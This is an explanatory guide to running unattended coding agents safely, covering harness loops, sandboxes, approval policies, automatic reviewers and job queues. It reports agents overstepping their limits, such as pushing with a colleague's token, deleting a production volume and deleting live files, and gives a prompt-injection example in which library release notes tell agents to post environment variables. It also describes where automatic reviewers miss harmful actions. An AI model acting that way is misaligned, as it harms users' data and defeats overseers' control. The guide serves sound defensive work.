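# Running autonomous coding agents safely in production

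## What an unattended coding agent is and how it does harm

A coding agent is a language model that writes code, runs commands and calls other tools in a loop until it signals that its task is done. Examples include Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex CLI from OpenAI and the open-source OpenHands. Many developers use one interactively. They type a request, watch the commands and approve or refuse the risky ones. In an unattended run, nobody watches the commands or decides which to allow. The agent starts with a task, some permissions and access to a few outside systems, and a person checks the outcome hours later.

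People run agents this way partly because the tasks have become too long to sit through. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published new measurements on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing a report in The Information, Faisal (2026) writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, but still fall short of people where the work needs judgment. OpenAI's figures for its own research work are more modest. Its agents completed 35% of tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article in the Russian technology press.

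The running example is an invented company, and all its numbers are illustrative. It has 40 services that use the same payment library, and each needs an upgrade to the new version. In the evening the company queues 40 jobs, one per service. Each job makes 250 tool calls, of which 245 read files, edit code or run tests inside the job's own working environment. The other five have outside effects, meaning they change something beyond that environment: the agent pushes a branch, opens a pull request (a proposal to merge the branch), comments on a ticket, triggers a deployment to staging (a rehearsal copy of production) and emails the service's owner. Overnight, the jobs make 10,000 tool calls, 200 of which have outside effects.

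### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. The harness, the program around the model, turns that text into actions:

1. The harness sends the model the task, its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the history of the run so far.
2. The model replies with a tool call, for example a command that runs the payment service's tests.
3. The harness checks the call against its rules and either carries it out or refuses it.
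4. The harness adds the result (test output, an error, a refusal) to the history and goes back to step 1.

The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, or when the harness reaches a limit on steps, time or money. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a source-code study of eleven agents, prints a condensed version of the smallest one, Mini-SWE-Agent. Each pass through the loop checks the limits, adds one to a counter, sends the model the full message list, runs the commands the model returns and appends their output to the list. The agent is about 100 lines of Python.

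The model can act only through step 3, so that is the natural place to check its actions. But one shell command can run a long script that the agent wrote in an earlier call, and a harness that checks only the command will miss what the script does.

### The parts of a production system

A production system adds other components around the loop. Each of the 40 jobs waits in a queue until a worker, a process that runs jobs, picks it up and starts a harness, which calls the model. Commands and edits run in a sandbox, an execution environment that limits which files, processes and networks the agent's code can reach. The model's replies, the tool calls and their results go into a session log, an append-only record outside the sandbox. Notes that later jobs may need ("this service's tests require a running database") go into memory. When the agent opens its pull request, the change must pass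 release gates, such as automated tests and reviews, before it goes any further.

All of this can go in a single container, as it first did in Managed Agents, Anthropic's hosted service for long-running agents. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains why the company abandoned that design. When a container failed, the session was lost. When a session hung, engineers could see only the event stream, which looked the same whether the cause was a harness bug, a lost packet or a dead container. To find out more, they had to open a shell in the container, which often also held user data. The code that the model wrote ran beside the credentials, so an attacker who could plant text where the agent would read it only had to get the model to read its own environment.

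Anthropic then split the service into session, harness and sandbox. The harness now calls the sandbox like any other tool, passing a name and an input and getting back a string. If the container fails, the model receives a failed tool call and can try again in a new container. If the harness crashes, a new one resumes from the session log. Access tokens are kept where code in the sandbox cannot reach them. Sessions also no longer wait for a container they may never use, which cut the median wait for the first piece of output by roughly 60%.

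The safety argument for the split is that the parts deserve different amounts of trust. Code in the sandbox comes from a model that reads web pages, packages and tickets written by strangers, and any of these may steer the model. If that code can also access the log, a bad run can damage the record of what it did.

The log also holds more than the model sees. A long run outgrows the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once, and many harnesses then replace older messages with a summary. Anthropic points out that nobody can reliably tell in advance which details later steps will need. A separate log keeps the details that the summary leaves out, so they can still be recovered.

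### How much real systems differ

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) compared the source code of 13 open-source agents. The number of tools the model can call ranged from zero to 37, with zero in Aider, where the user does the navigating. Rombaut counted seven ways of shortening a history that has grown too long. Eleven of the 13 agents combined several kinds of loop, such as a plain act-and-observe cycle with a generate-test-repair cycle. Among the systems Barbaste and colleagues studied, the largest has several hundred times as much code as the smallest.

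The differences that matter most for an unattended run are when the loop ends, what happens when the agent repeats itself, and where its commands run. Barbaste and colleagues studied the eight systems below in their July 2026 versions, except for Claude Code, for which the newest source code they had was from March.

| System | When the loop ends | Response to repetition | Isolation of commands |
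|---|---|---|---|
| Mini-SWE-Agent | Exit message, or a limit on steps, cost or time | Stops after a set number of malformed replies | Container or similar, operator's choice |
| OpenHands | Agent reaches its "finished" state | Detects five patterns of being stuck | Container or remote workspace |
| Claude Code | Model ends its turn | None | Operating-system sandbox, off by default |
| Codex CLI | Model ends its turn | None | Operating-system sandbox |
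| Gemini CLI | Model ends its turn, or 100 turns | Five identical calls abort the loop | Operating-system sandbox or container |
| Hermes | Text answer that passes a check, or 90 iterations | Warns; the hard stop is off by default | Depends on the backend; none when run locally |
| OpenCode | No more tool calls; no default cap | Three identical calls raise a permission question | None |
| Pi | No more tool calls; no cap | None | None built in |

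An operator who leaves Pi or OpenCode running overnight with default settings therefore has to provide both the step limit and the sandbox from outside the agent. Neither study tested the agents against each other, so the comparison shows what each product lacks but gives little evidence about which does less harm in use.

The extra machinery does not seem to improve success on the task itself by much. Mini-SWE-Agent's developers reported over 74% on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real GitHub issues, against 77.6% for the far larger OpenHands. Both figures are self-reported and come from different models, so the gap is weak evidence either way. According to Barbaste and colleagues, most of the additional code in the production systems serves safety, user experience and extensibility. In their review *Externalization in LLM Agents*, Zhou, Chai and colleagues (2026) make a stronger claim,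 based on judgment rather than measurement, that many of the largest gains in reliability come from changing the system around the model.

### What changes when nobody watches

A harness built for interactive use asks the user for permission before a risky action. When the agent runs unattended, nobody is there to answer, so the harness must handle the prompt another way. Claude Code's background sub-agents treat every such prompt as a refusal, and OpenCode does the same when it runs without an interface. Gemini CLI has a mode for scripted use that approves everything. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model approves or blocks actions in the user's place. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, if that model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no interface for asking.

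It is hard to say how much protection is lost when no human is watching. By Anthropic's count, users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, partly from fatigue and presumably partly because most actions are fine. But a person at the keyboard also notices problems that don't trigger a prompt, such as an agent that has spent twenty minutes in the wrong directory.

That kind of error matters because each result stays in the history and shapes the next step. An agent that misreads the library's current version at call 12 might then read the wrong migration guide, edit the wrong functions and write tests that confirm the edits. If 999 calls in 1,000 are right, errors are independent and the agent never corrects one, the chance that a job of 250 calls contains no error is 0.999^250, or about 78%, so roughly nine of the 40 jobs would contain at least one. This estimate is too high because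 real agents correct many of their errors. But assuming independence understates how bad the worst night could be. The 40 jobs share one set of instructions and one library, so a misunderstanding in one job could well turn up in all of them.

Failed runs also tend to be longer. Rombaut cites trajectory studies in which failed runs were 12–82% longer than successful ones and failed attempts used up to four times the resources. Some of these studies ran different agents on different models, so they cannot show whether the harness or the model causes the difference. Either way, an operator who pays for 40 runs a night has reason to set a limit on each run.

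Retries can also cause harm. A developer whose session crashes checks what has already happened before starting again, but a queue normally just hands the job to another worker. *Long-Running AI Agent Runtime in 2026*, an engineering blog post, explains that queues and workflow engines default to *at-least-once* delivery, in which a job may run more than once but does not get lost. If a worker crashes after emailing the service's owner but before recording that it did, the owner gets the email twice. That is only an annoyance, but repeating a staging deployment may overwrite somebody's test.

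### Three sources of harm

An agent can do damage because it makes a mistake, because an outsider has misled it, or because it goes further than anyone allowed. This distinction follows Anthropic's and is useful mainly because a control that catches one kind of failure can be nearly useless against another.

The most familiar way an agent does harm is by making a plain mistake. For example, it runs a migration on what it takes to be its own test database, but all 40 services share that database. Release gates catch mistakes in the code, but a mistaken action during the run takes effect before the code reaches any gate. The operator therefore needs narrow permissions that keep the agent away from the shared database, and a way to undo any mistaken actions that the permissions don't prevent.

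Prompt injection is text in something the agent reads that it wrongly follows as an instruction. An attacker adds a line to the payment library's release notes telling automated upgrade tools to post their environment variables to a web address "for validation", and the agent complies. Tests on the finished code also come too late to prevent this. The important controls are a sandbox, limits on which network destinations the code can contact, and keeping credentials from the agent. Version control for the agent's memory also matters, because an injected instruction saved in its notes can steer later jobs.

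The third source, overeagerness, involves no attacker and often no error of reasoning. For example, an agent whose push fails because its credential lacks permission might find a colleague's access token in a nearby file and push with that. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an action as overeager if the prompt did not authorise it, explicitly or implicitly, and it either changes something or reads from a listed sensitive location. In one of the paper's scenarios, a user asks an agent to tidy a directory of five files, one of which is the only copy of the production credentials. Three of four agent products deleted that file. A benchmark that scores only the finished task would pass such a run because the directory was tidied.

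Qu and colleagues tested coding agents on 500 scenarios in about 7,500 runs. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI took overeager actions in 5.4–27.7% of runs, depending on the model. OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask before it continues, took them in 0.2–4.5%. When an agent runs overnight with nobody there to answer, stopping to ask avoids harm but leaves the task, such as a library upgrade, unfinished.

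In the same study, Claude Code overstepped in none of the paired scenarios when the prompt spelled out what the agent was allowed to do, but in 17.1% of them without that passage. Qu and colleagues treat including the passage as a flaw in benchmark design, since an agent that reads the limits no longer has to infer them. For an operator, the result is a reason to state the scope in every job.

It is not enough, though. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) took 100 real coding sessions, cut each one off midway and had another model play the user and the tools for up to three more exchanges. They tested three models in three situations, for 900 runs in all. Most runs stayed within bounds, and about seven in ten got the lowest possible score for overeagerness. When a push was rejected and a colleague's credential was within reach,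 the models used the credential in 1–6 runs out of 100. If all 40 pushes failed in the same way one night, that rate would mean somewhere between zero and two or three jobs acting under another person's name. In another situation, which involved a write-protected file, Lim and Neo added an explicit prohibition to the project's instructions. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra then stopped bypassing the protection entirely, but Kimi K3 continued to bypass it.

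So the limits on the agent's authority also have to be enforced outside the model, through an approval policy in the harness and credentials that work only for the current job. The operator can use the session log to find harmful actions that these limits don't prevent, because an overeager run can look like a success from the pull request alone.

Anthropic also lists a misaligned model pursuing its own goal as a possible cause, but wrote that it had not seen this in practice. A harness that blocks the forbidden push does so regardless of the cause.

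## Deciding what the agent may do without asking

An approval policy sets which actions the agent may take freely, which need a decision first, and which the harness refuses. The harness can block a forbidden push, for example, only if somebody has already decided which pushes to forbid. Before an unattended run, the operator has to settle doubtful cases or arrange for something else to decide them during the run.

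### Sorting the actions before the run

For the library upgrade, the operator could draw up the policy like this:

1. List every action the job needs, including what it reads. Running one of the 40 jobs with a person watching gives a first version of the list.
2. For each action, ask whether someone could reverse it, and how long that would take.
3. Ask how far the effects reach: the job's own files, one repository, a system that other teams share, or customers.
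4. Allow an action that is easy to reverse and stays close to the job, refuse one that is hard to reverse and reaches far, and require a decision for anything in between.
5. Refuse whatever is not on the list.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a 0–10 scale, based on the same two questions, that the company used to grade harm in real sessions. Overwriting a scratch file scores 0, deleting rows from a production database scores 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scores 10.

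For the five outside effects in the example, the result might be:

| Action | Reversible? | Reach | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a branch | Yes, by deleting the branch | One repository | Allow, to the job's own new branch |
| Open a pull request | Yes, by closing it | The service's reviewers | Allow, one per job |
| Comment on a ticket | Mostly, though followers may have read it | People following the ticket | Allow, on the job's own ticket |
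| Deploy to staging | Only if the previous version is still available | Everyone who tests on staging | Decide first |
| Email the service's owner | No | One colleague | Decide first |

The harness blocks merges, production deployments and force pushes (which overwrite a branch's history), because no job needs them. It saves the 40 emails as drafts, and a person sends them in the morning after checking that the upgrades worked. If the rest of the job depends on the deployments, a fixed rule or a second model has to decide overnight whether to allow them.

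An action can affect more than its description suggests, even one as apparently local and harmless as "delete files in the test folder." TechRadar's *'I broke something'* retells a developer's account, since deleted from Reddit, of an agent that was cleaning out a test folder. The folder contained 614 junctions, which look like ordinary Windows folders but point somewhere else, in this case to the developer's live files. The agent followed them and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes, along with the Git history needed to restore them.

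A good list of permitted actions also doesn't help if the agent can find credentials that allow more. At PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, an agent working in staging ran into a credential problem and deleted a storage volume to fix it. According to the founder's account in Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds*, the agent had found credentials for the hosting provider that were unrelated to its task but allowed deletion, and the provider required no confirmation. The volume held production data and the newest backups, and the latest copy the company could recover was three months old. The agent also broke safety rules that PocketOS had written into the project's configuration.

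The agent's permissions should also cover what it may read. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes a coding assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, read all of the computer's variables instead, and leaked live passwords. The story seems to rest on a security vendor's data, but any agent that can read a whole machine could do the same.

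### Dividing the work between sandbox and policy

The sandbox limits what the agent's commands can do, and the approval policy determines when the agent must get permission to exceed those limits. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the settings the company used for its own engineers in May 2026, which show how the two work together.

OpenAI's settings permit two sandbox modes. In read-only mode, Codex can read files but needs approval to edit them or run commands. In workspace-write mode, it can also edit files and run commands inside the project directory. Codex has a third mode, which removes the sandbox, but OpenAI's administrators left it off the list of permitted modes. They keep that list in a requirements file that users cannot override, so engineers can't switch the sandbox off.

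Command-prefix rules then make exceptions for commands that need to run outside the sandbox. Each rule specifies the first words of a command and whether to allow it, block it, or require approval. One of OpenAI's rules allows `gh pr view` and `gh pr list`, which only read pull requests on GitHub. Another allows three `kubectl` commands that inspect a server cluster without changing it.

Prefix rules compare only the start of a command, so a rule that allows `git push origin` also allows `git push origin upgrade --force`. To restrict each of the 40 jobs to its own branch, the operator needs a check at the repository itself or in a proxy in front of it.

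OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two further protections. Even in workspace-write mode, the `.git` folder, where Git keeps a project's history, stays read-only, so committing finished work also requires approval or a rule. When a tool connects Codex to an outside service, Codex always asks before making a call that the tool's own description marks as destructive, so this protection depends on destructive calls being labelled correctly.

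An operator who moves such a set-up from a laptop to an overnight queue should check Codex's approval policy and Claude Code's starting mode. If the approval policy is `never`, Codex never asks for approval, so an automatic reviewer has nothing to review and only the sandbox and the fixed rules limit the agent. To have requests judged overnight, the operator must keep the policy at `on-request` and send the requests to the reviewer. Claude Code's starting mode depends on how a session begins. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November 2026 interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, while sessions started from a script or through Anthropic's developer kit still started in manual mode.

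### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many commands in a row stop reading them. Claude Code users accepted 97% of permission prompts in Anthropic's newer count, compared with 93% in the earlier one. But they reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval.

To test how well people review permission prompts, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for what the testers thought was a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

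The testers were probably less careful than a developer on a real project, because none of their own code was at stake. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it was comparing the testers with its own product. The decline within a session is harder to attribute to either of these factors.

Users also avoid the prompts altogether. By June 2026, about half of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules covered a whole language interpreter such as Python, which can run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports the same habit among OpenAI's own staff, a sizable minority of whom allowed every command that begins with `python`.

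A sandbox removes many prompts because the agent no longer needs permission for commands that cannot reach anything important. Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that before the sandbox existed, Windows users had to approve nearly every command or give the agent full access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing reduced prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. This figure does not directly measure safety, because it would have been the same if the sandbox had let a harmful command run without a prompt. People may pay more attention to each prompt when there are fewer of them, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

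### Automatic reviewers

OpenAI and Anthropic both offer a second model that judges the agent's actions, but the two reviewers check different actions and see different evidence.

*Auto-review* describes OpenAI's reviewer of the same name, which looks only at Codex's requests to cross the sandbox boundary or make tool calls that need approval. It changes who answers these requests but leaves the agent's limits the same. The reviewer reads a condensed transcript, including tool outputs, and the proposed action. It refuses critical risks and approves high risks only if the user has clearly authorised them. If the reviewer crashes or times out, the action does not run. After a refusal, Codex has to find a materially safer route or stop. The turn ends after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews.

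Trębacz and colleagues give an illustrative snapshot of OpenAI's internal use in which 9,280 of 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox and the other 720 went to the reviewer. The reviewer refused seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of these refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

Anthropic's auto mode does not depend on a sandbox. Its classifier checks shell commands, web requests and edits outside the project, but skips file reads and edits inside the project. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence its decisions, and text planted in a web page doesn't reach it. However, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", for example, the classifier can't tell whether the agent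 looked up that name or made it up.

The two companies have published these error rates:

| Reviewer | Cases | Harmless actions stopped | Harmful actions missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 0.4% | |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 52 real overeager actions | | 17% |
| Auto mode, March 2026 | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | | 5.7% |
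| Auto mode, August 2026 | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | | 11% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research, after fixes | | 7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Real requests that users had approved | 0.9% | |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic overeager actions | | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Synthetic prompt injections | | 0.7% |

The 17% miss rate is the most relevant figure for an unattended run because it comes from real sessions, but it is also the least certain. Nine misses in 52 cases are compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out actions that nobody noticed. OpenAI's 0.9% figure is based on counting everything users approved as harmless, which is doubtful given approval fatigue.

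How reliably Claude Code's auto mode stops harmful actions depends heavily on the kind of task. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a test on 128 deliberately ambiguous server-administration tasks, in which auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. Many of those actions never reached auto mode's classifier because the agent made its changes by editing files inside the project.

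Anthropic also commissioned a comparison of the two products' resistance to prompt injection. None of 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. But only 0.09% succeeded against Claude models with no reviewer, so the models account for most of the difference.

Anthropic examined the real overeager actions that the classifier missed and found that it usually identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission for a force push. In an overnight run, the user's only consent is the job description. A reviewer can check a deployment against "Upgrade the payment library and deploy to staging once the tests pass", whereas "get the upgrade done" could seem to cover almost anything.

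A command can have effects that even a precise request doesn't mention. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed exactly the command the user had asked for: a compiled deployment tool that also overwrote a source file, and a database migration that also dropped three tables. The paper's alternative, CAPER, first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. The reports showed that the file had been overwritten and the database had shrunk, and CAPER blocked both commands. The median decision took 3.2 seconds, about as long as without the report. A trial run helps less with the email in the example, because the email has its effect when a person reads it.

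### What an error rate means for one night

Suppose 5 of the night's 10,000 actions are harmful. A reviewer checks every action, misses 20% of the harmful ones and wrongly stops 1% of the harmless ones.

- Harmless actions stopped: 9,995 × 0.01, or about 100.
- Harmful actions missed, on average: 5 × 0.2 = 1.
- Chance of missing at least one: 1 − 0.8^5, or about 67%.

On average, the reviewer stops four of the five harmful actions and wrongly stops about 100 harmless ones, so anyone checking the stopped actions in the morning finds about 25 false alarms for each real one. Approval fatigue can easily return at that rate. If the reviewer checked only the 200 actions that affect things outside the sandbox, and all five harmful actions were among them, it would wrongly stop about two actions instead of 100 and miss no more harmful ones. That favours reviewing only those 200 actions, as long as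 the sandbox contains the effects of everything else.

The 67% figure holds only if the misses are independent. If the five harmful actions are the same mistake made five times, a reviewer that accepts it once will probably accept it again. In the extreme case, where the reviewer makes the same decision every time, the chance of any miss falls to 20%, but a miss lets all five actions through.

Narrowing an agent's permissions can reduce risk as much as improving the reviewer. If a reviewer has an independent 20% chance of missing each harmful attempt, its chance of missing at least one in five is 67%. Narrower permissions that cut the attempts from five to two would lower that chance to 36%, while halving the reviewer's miss rate would lower it to 41%. The operator also has more control over the permissions than over the reviewer's miss rate.

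### Whether better models justify looser limits

Some operators already loosen the limits as models improve, and the developers are moving in the same direction. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps on three of its paid plans. Trębacz and colleagues want agents that deserve the same permissions as employees, and suggest this could happen as soon as late 2026. Anthropic says that business customers who use auto mode ship about 25% more pull requests, although teams that adopt it may have been more productive anyway. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

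The evidence on whether models stay within their authority is less encouraging. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 286 tasks based on real cases of overreach. The forbidden actions were technically possible, so only the instructions held the agents back. Across four models and three harnesses, agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. More reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.1%, against 19.3% with less). Ordinary pressures in the task led to overreach more often than malicious instructions did.

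Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. This is a correlation, and cautious agents may be both more likely to ask and less likely to overstep. Operators also can't rely on the model to ask, because *DelegationBench* (2026) found that models ask less often when acting than their own judgments suggest they should.

Newer models have not consistently been better at staying within the limits they are given. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the company's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within scope and authorisation. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports that the model had also become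 better at finishing tasks without giving up early. Operators want that persistence in an overnight run, but it can also lead an agent to exceed its limits.

The evidence on its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, is mixed. In its system card, OpenAI reports that the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found that it took unsanctioned action in simulated cybersecurity tests more often than earlier OpenAI models. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that it did so in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's standard safeguards were off in these tests, and the model may have detected that it was in a simulation. The findings can both be true because the tasks were so different.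 A library upgrade is more like OpenAI's coding tasks, but in some of AISI's tests the model continued even after explicit instructions had put the target out of scope.

Loosening limits one action at a time makes more sense than loosening them all because a new model has arrived. Suppose an agent makes 40 staging deployments a night for five nights, and all 200 succeed. If the deployments are independent, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, at 95% confidence. That may be low enough to let staging deployments run without review, because the team can redeploy the old version, but it would be far too high for deleting production data. When the operator switches models, the count should restart from zero, because the new model may be worse at staying within its limits.

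## Queueing jobs and retrying them without repeating their effects

The approval policy lets each of the 40 jobs deploy to staging once. A job can still deploy twice without the agent breaking any rule, because a worker crash or a lost network reply can trigger a retry. An overnight queue needs retries because nobody is there to restart failed work, but it is difficult to retry a job without repeating the effects it has already had.

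### The life of a job

Each library upgrade goes through the queue like this:

1. The operator submits the job: an identifier, the service to upgrade, the task description, the limits, and the identity under which the agent acts.
2. A free worker takes the job and receives a lease, a claim that expires after a set time. Until then, the queue hides the job from other workers.
3. While the agent works, the worker sends heartbeats, short messages that extend the lease.
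4. When the agent has finished, the worker saves the result and then deletes the job from the queue.
5. If the heartbeats stop, the lease runs out and another worker can take the job as a second attempt.
6. After a set number of failed attempts, the queue moves the job to a separate list for a person to look at. Engineers call this list a dead-letter queue.

For jobs of unknown length, AWS's manual for its hosted queue, *Processing messages in a timely manner in Amazon SQS*, suggests starting with a lease of about two minutes and extending it by two minutes every minute, so that a crashed worker holds up its job only briefly. SQS ends every lease after 12 hours, even if the worker keeps extending it. That is long enough for a library upgrade, but the operator would have to split a job that takes several days, or use the queue only to start it and track its progress elsewhere.

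A worker can also give a job back, for example if its disk is full. AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* explains that setting the lease to zero lets another worker take the job immediately. AWS advises against limiting a job to one attempt, because SQS may count a delivery that never reached the worker.

A queue that never loses a job may deliver it twice. The agent's work and the deletion in step 4 happen in different systems, so a worker can crash after finishing a job but before deleting it, and the next worker then repeats the job. If workers deleted jobs before starting them, a crash would lose the job. AWS's *Setting Visibility Timeout in Amazon SQS* warns that a lease on a standard queue doesn't guarantee single delivery, and tells developers to write code that can handle a repeat.

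AWS also sells a first-in, first-out queue that it advertises as offering "exactly-once processing". The queue doesn't add duplicates, but it keeps each message until a worker deletes it. If a worker comments on a ticket and crashes before deleting the message, another worker can pick up the job and comment again. The queue detects repeated submissions only within five minutes, so if a script resubmits all 40 jobs after ten minutes, the company ends up with 80 jobs.

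A lease can also expire while the first worker is still alive. If a worker's machine freezes for five minutes and a second worker takes the job, the first can resume when its machine recovers, leaving two agents pushing to the same branch. The usual defence is fencing, which means numbering the attempts and rejecting writes from all but the newest. Van Dongen (2026), in *Agent checkpointing is far from production-grade resiliency*, argues that agent frameworks leave this to the developer, but the post advertises Restate, a product that includes fencing, and offers no measurements. Fencing also works only where the receiving system checks the attempt number. The company can build that check into its session log and Git proxy, but probably not into an outside mail server.

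### Capping concurrency, time and spending

Symphony, an orchestrator that OpenAI uses for its own coding agents, takes its jobs from an issue tracker. As Kotliarskyi, Zhu and Brock (2026), in *An open-source spec for Codex orchestration*, describe it, every open ticket gets its own workspace and an agent that works until the ticket is done. Symphony keeps a list of the tickets it has claimed, which of them are running and which are waiting for a retry. All Things How, a technology site, lists these defaults:

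| Limit | Default | Use in the library upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| Agents running at once | 10 | Protects the shared test systems and the model provider's rate limit |
| Turns per worker run | 20 | Stops an agent that keeps working without finishing |
| Length of one turn | 1 hour | Stops a turn that never ends |
| Time without activity | 5 minutes | Restarts an agent that has stalled |
| Longest wait between retries | 5 minutes | Keeps a failed job from waiting too long |

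The wait between retries grows exponentially up to that maximum, so a model provider that has just recovered from an outage doesn't receive all the failed jobs at once. Symphony also terminates and restarts an agent that shows no activity for too long (gyliu513, 2026). The inactivity limit needs some care, because a test suite that prints nothing for six minutes could look the same as a stalled agent. A heartbeat doesn't solve this, because it shows only that the worker is alive, not whether the agent is making progress.

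Symphony also checks the tickets of running agents and stops any agent whose ticket has closed. An engineer can therefore cancel a job from a phone by closing its ticket. But the agent usually updates the ticket itself, so if it finishes the upgrade without changing the status, Symphony may start another run on finished work.

The retry count needs to survive a crash as well. Symphony keeps its counts in memory. After a restart, it can rebuild its list of work from the tracker without a database, but the tracker doesn't contain the counts, so a job that keeps crashing the whole orchestrator could start again at attempt one each time. Van Dongen recommends storing the count and the retry schedule with the job's other saved state.

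Spending limits should likewise cover all attempts together. If the company allows three attempts per job and $15 per attempt (illustrative figures), the 40 jobs could cost up to $1,800. With a limit of $15 per job, they could cost at most $600. The defaults above do not include such a limit, but an operator can add one because Symphony counts the tokens each session uses.

With ten agents at once and 90 minutes per job (also illustrative), the upgrades take six hours. It makes sense to run one job alone first and release the other 39 only if its tests and deployment succeed. That way, a misunderstanding shared by all the jobs damages only one service before it is stopped. This adds 90 minutes unless the first job can run in the afternoon.

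### Durable execution

If a job crashes at call 240 of 250, restarting it from the beginning wastes nearly all its work. Durable execution avoids this by saving each completed step outside the running process. The saved record should include the model's replies, tool call results, approvals, timers and retry counts.

After a crash, the platform restarts the harness's code from the beginning. When the code reaches a step already in the record, the platform returns the saved result instead of repeating the step. Engineers call this replay. The harness passes through the first 239 calls quickly, without paying for a model reply or running a test, and then continues normally from the first step with no saved result.

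Replay has to take the model's replies from the record because the model may answer differently the second time. Suppose the model's reply at step 12 was to run the tests, and the record holds their output. If replay called the model again, the new reply might be to edit a file instead, and the harness would then return the recorded test output as the result of the edit. From then on, the record would describe a run that never happened. Replay also has to take from the record anything else that can change between runs, such as the current time or a random identifier.

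The code can also change before a job finishes. Van Dongen gives the example of a tool that returns a fraud risk from 0 to 10 and, after an update, from 0 to 100. If the old tool returned a 10, the highest risk, and the agent resumed after the update, it would read the 10 on the new scale, treat the transaction as safe and miss the fraud. Each job should therefore finish on the version of the harness and tools that it started with. If the company updates its harness at midnight, upgrade jobs already running should stay on the old version and only new jobs should use the new one.

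Saving each completed step lets a job resume more precisely than saving occasional checkpoints. For example, one tool might comment on a ticket, trigger a staging deployment and save an email draft. If the worker crashes after the deployment and the last checkpoint was before the tool call, a restart repeats the comment and the deployment. If the platform recorded each action separately, the restart only has to save the email draft.

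Temporal, which sells a durable execution platform, built an extension for OpenAI's agent toolkit that does this for model calls and sandbox commands. In *Introducing Temporal and agentic sandboxes*, Ruhe and Steving (2026) claim that an agent resumes exactly where it left off after a crash and uses no computing power while it waits for input. The post shows the design in code but reports no test of how well it survives failures.

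On any such platform, a worker can still crash after the deployment service accepts a request but before the worker saves the result. On replay, the step looks unfinished, so the platform runs it again. Repeating a test run is harmless, but sending an email twice is not. Van Dongen lists "exactly-once RPC" (remote calls that take effect once) among Restate's features, but no platform can guarantee that for an outside service that doesn't recognise repeated requests.

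### How Anthropic and Cursor recover

Anthropic's Managed Agents service uses the session log for recovery. The harness writes each event to the log as it happens. If the harness fails, its replacement needs only the session's identifier to fetch the log and continue from the last event. If a sandbox fails, the model decides whether to try again in a new one.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, first had each worker pick up an agent and run it to completion. In *What we've learned building cloud agents*, a May 2026 post, Ma writes that this version often had "one 9" of reliability, or about 90%. The engineers noticed they were starting to rebuild features Temporal already offered, such as retries and scheduling across machines, so they moved the agent loop to Temporal. Ma credits that move alone with raising reliability above two nines, or 99%. Temporal now handles more than 50 million actions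 a day for Cursor.

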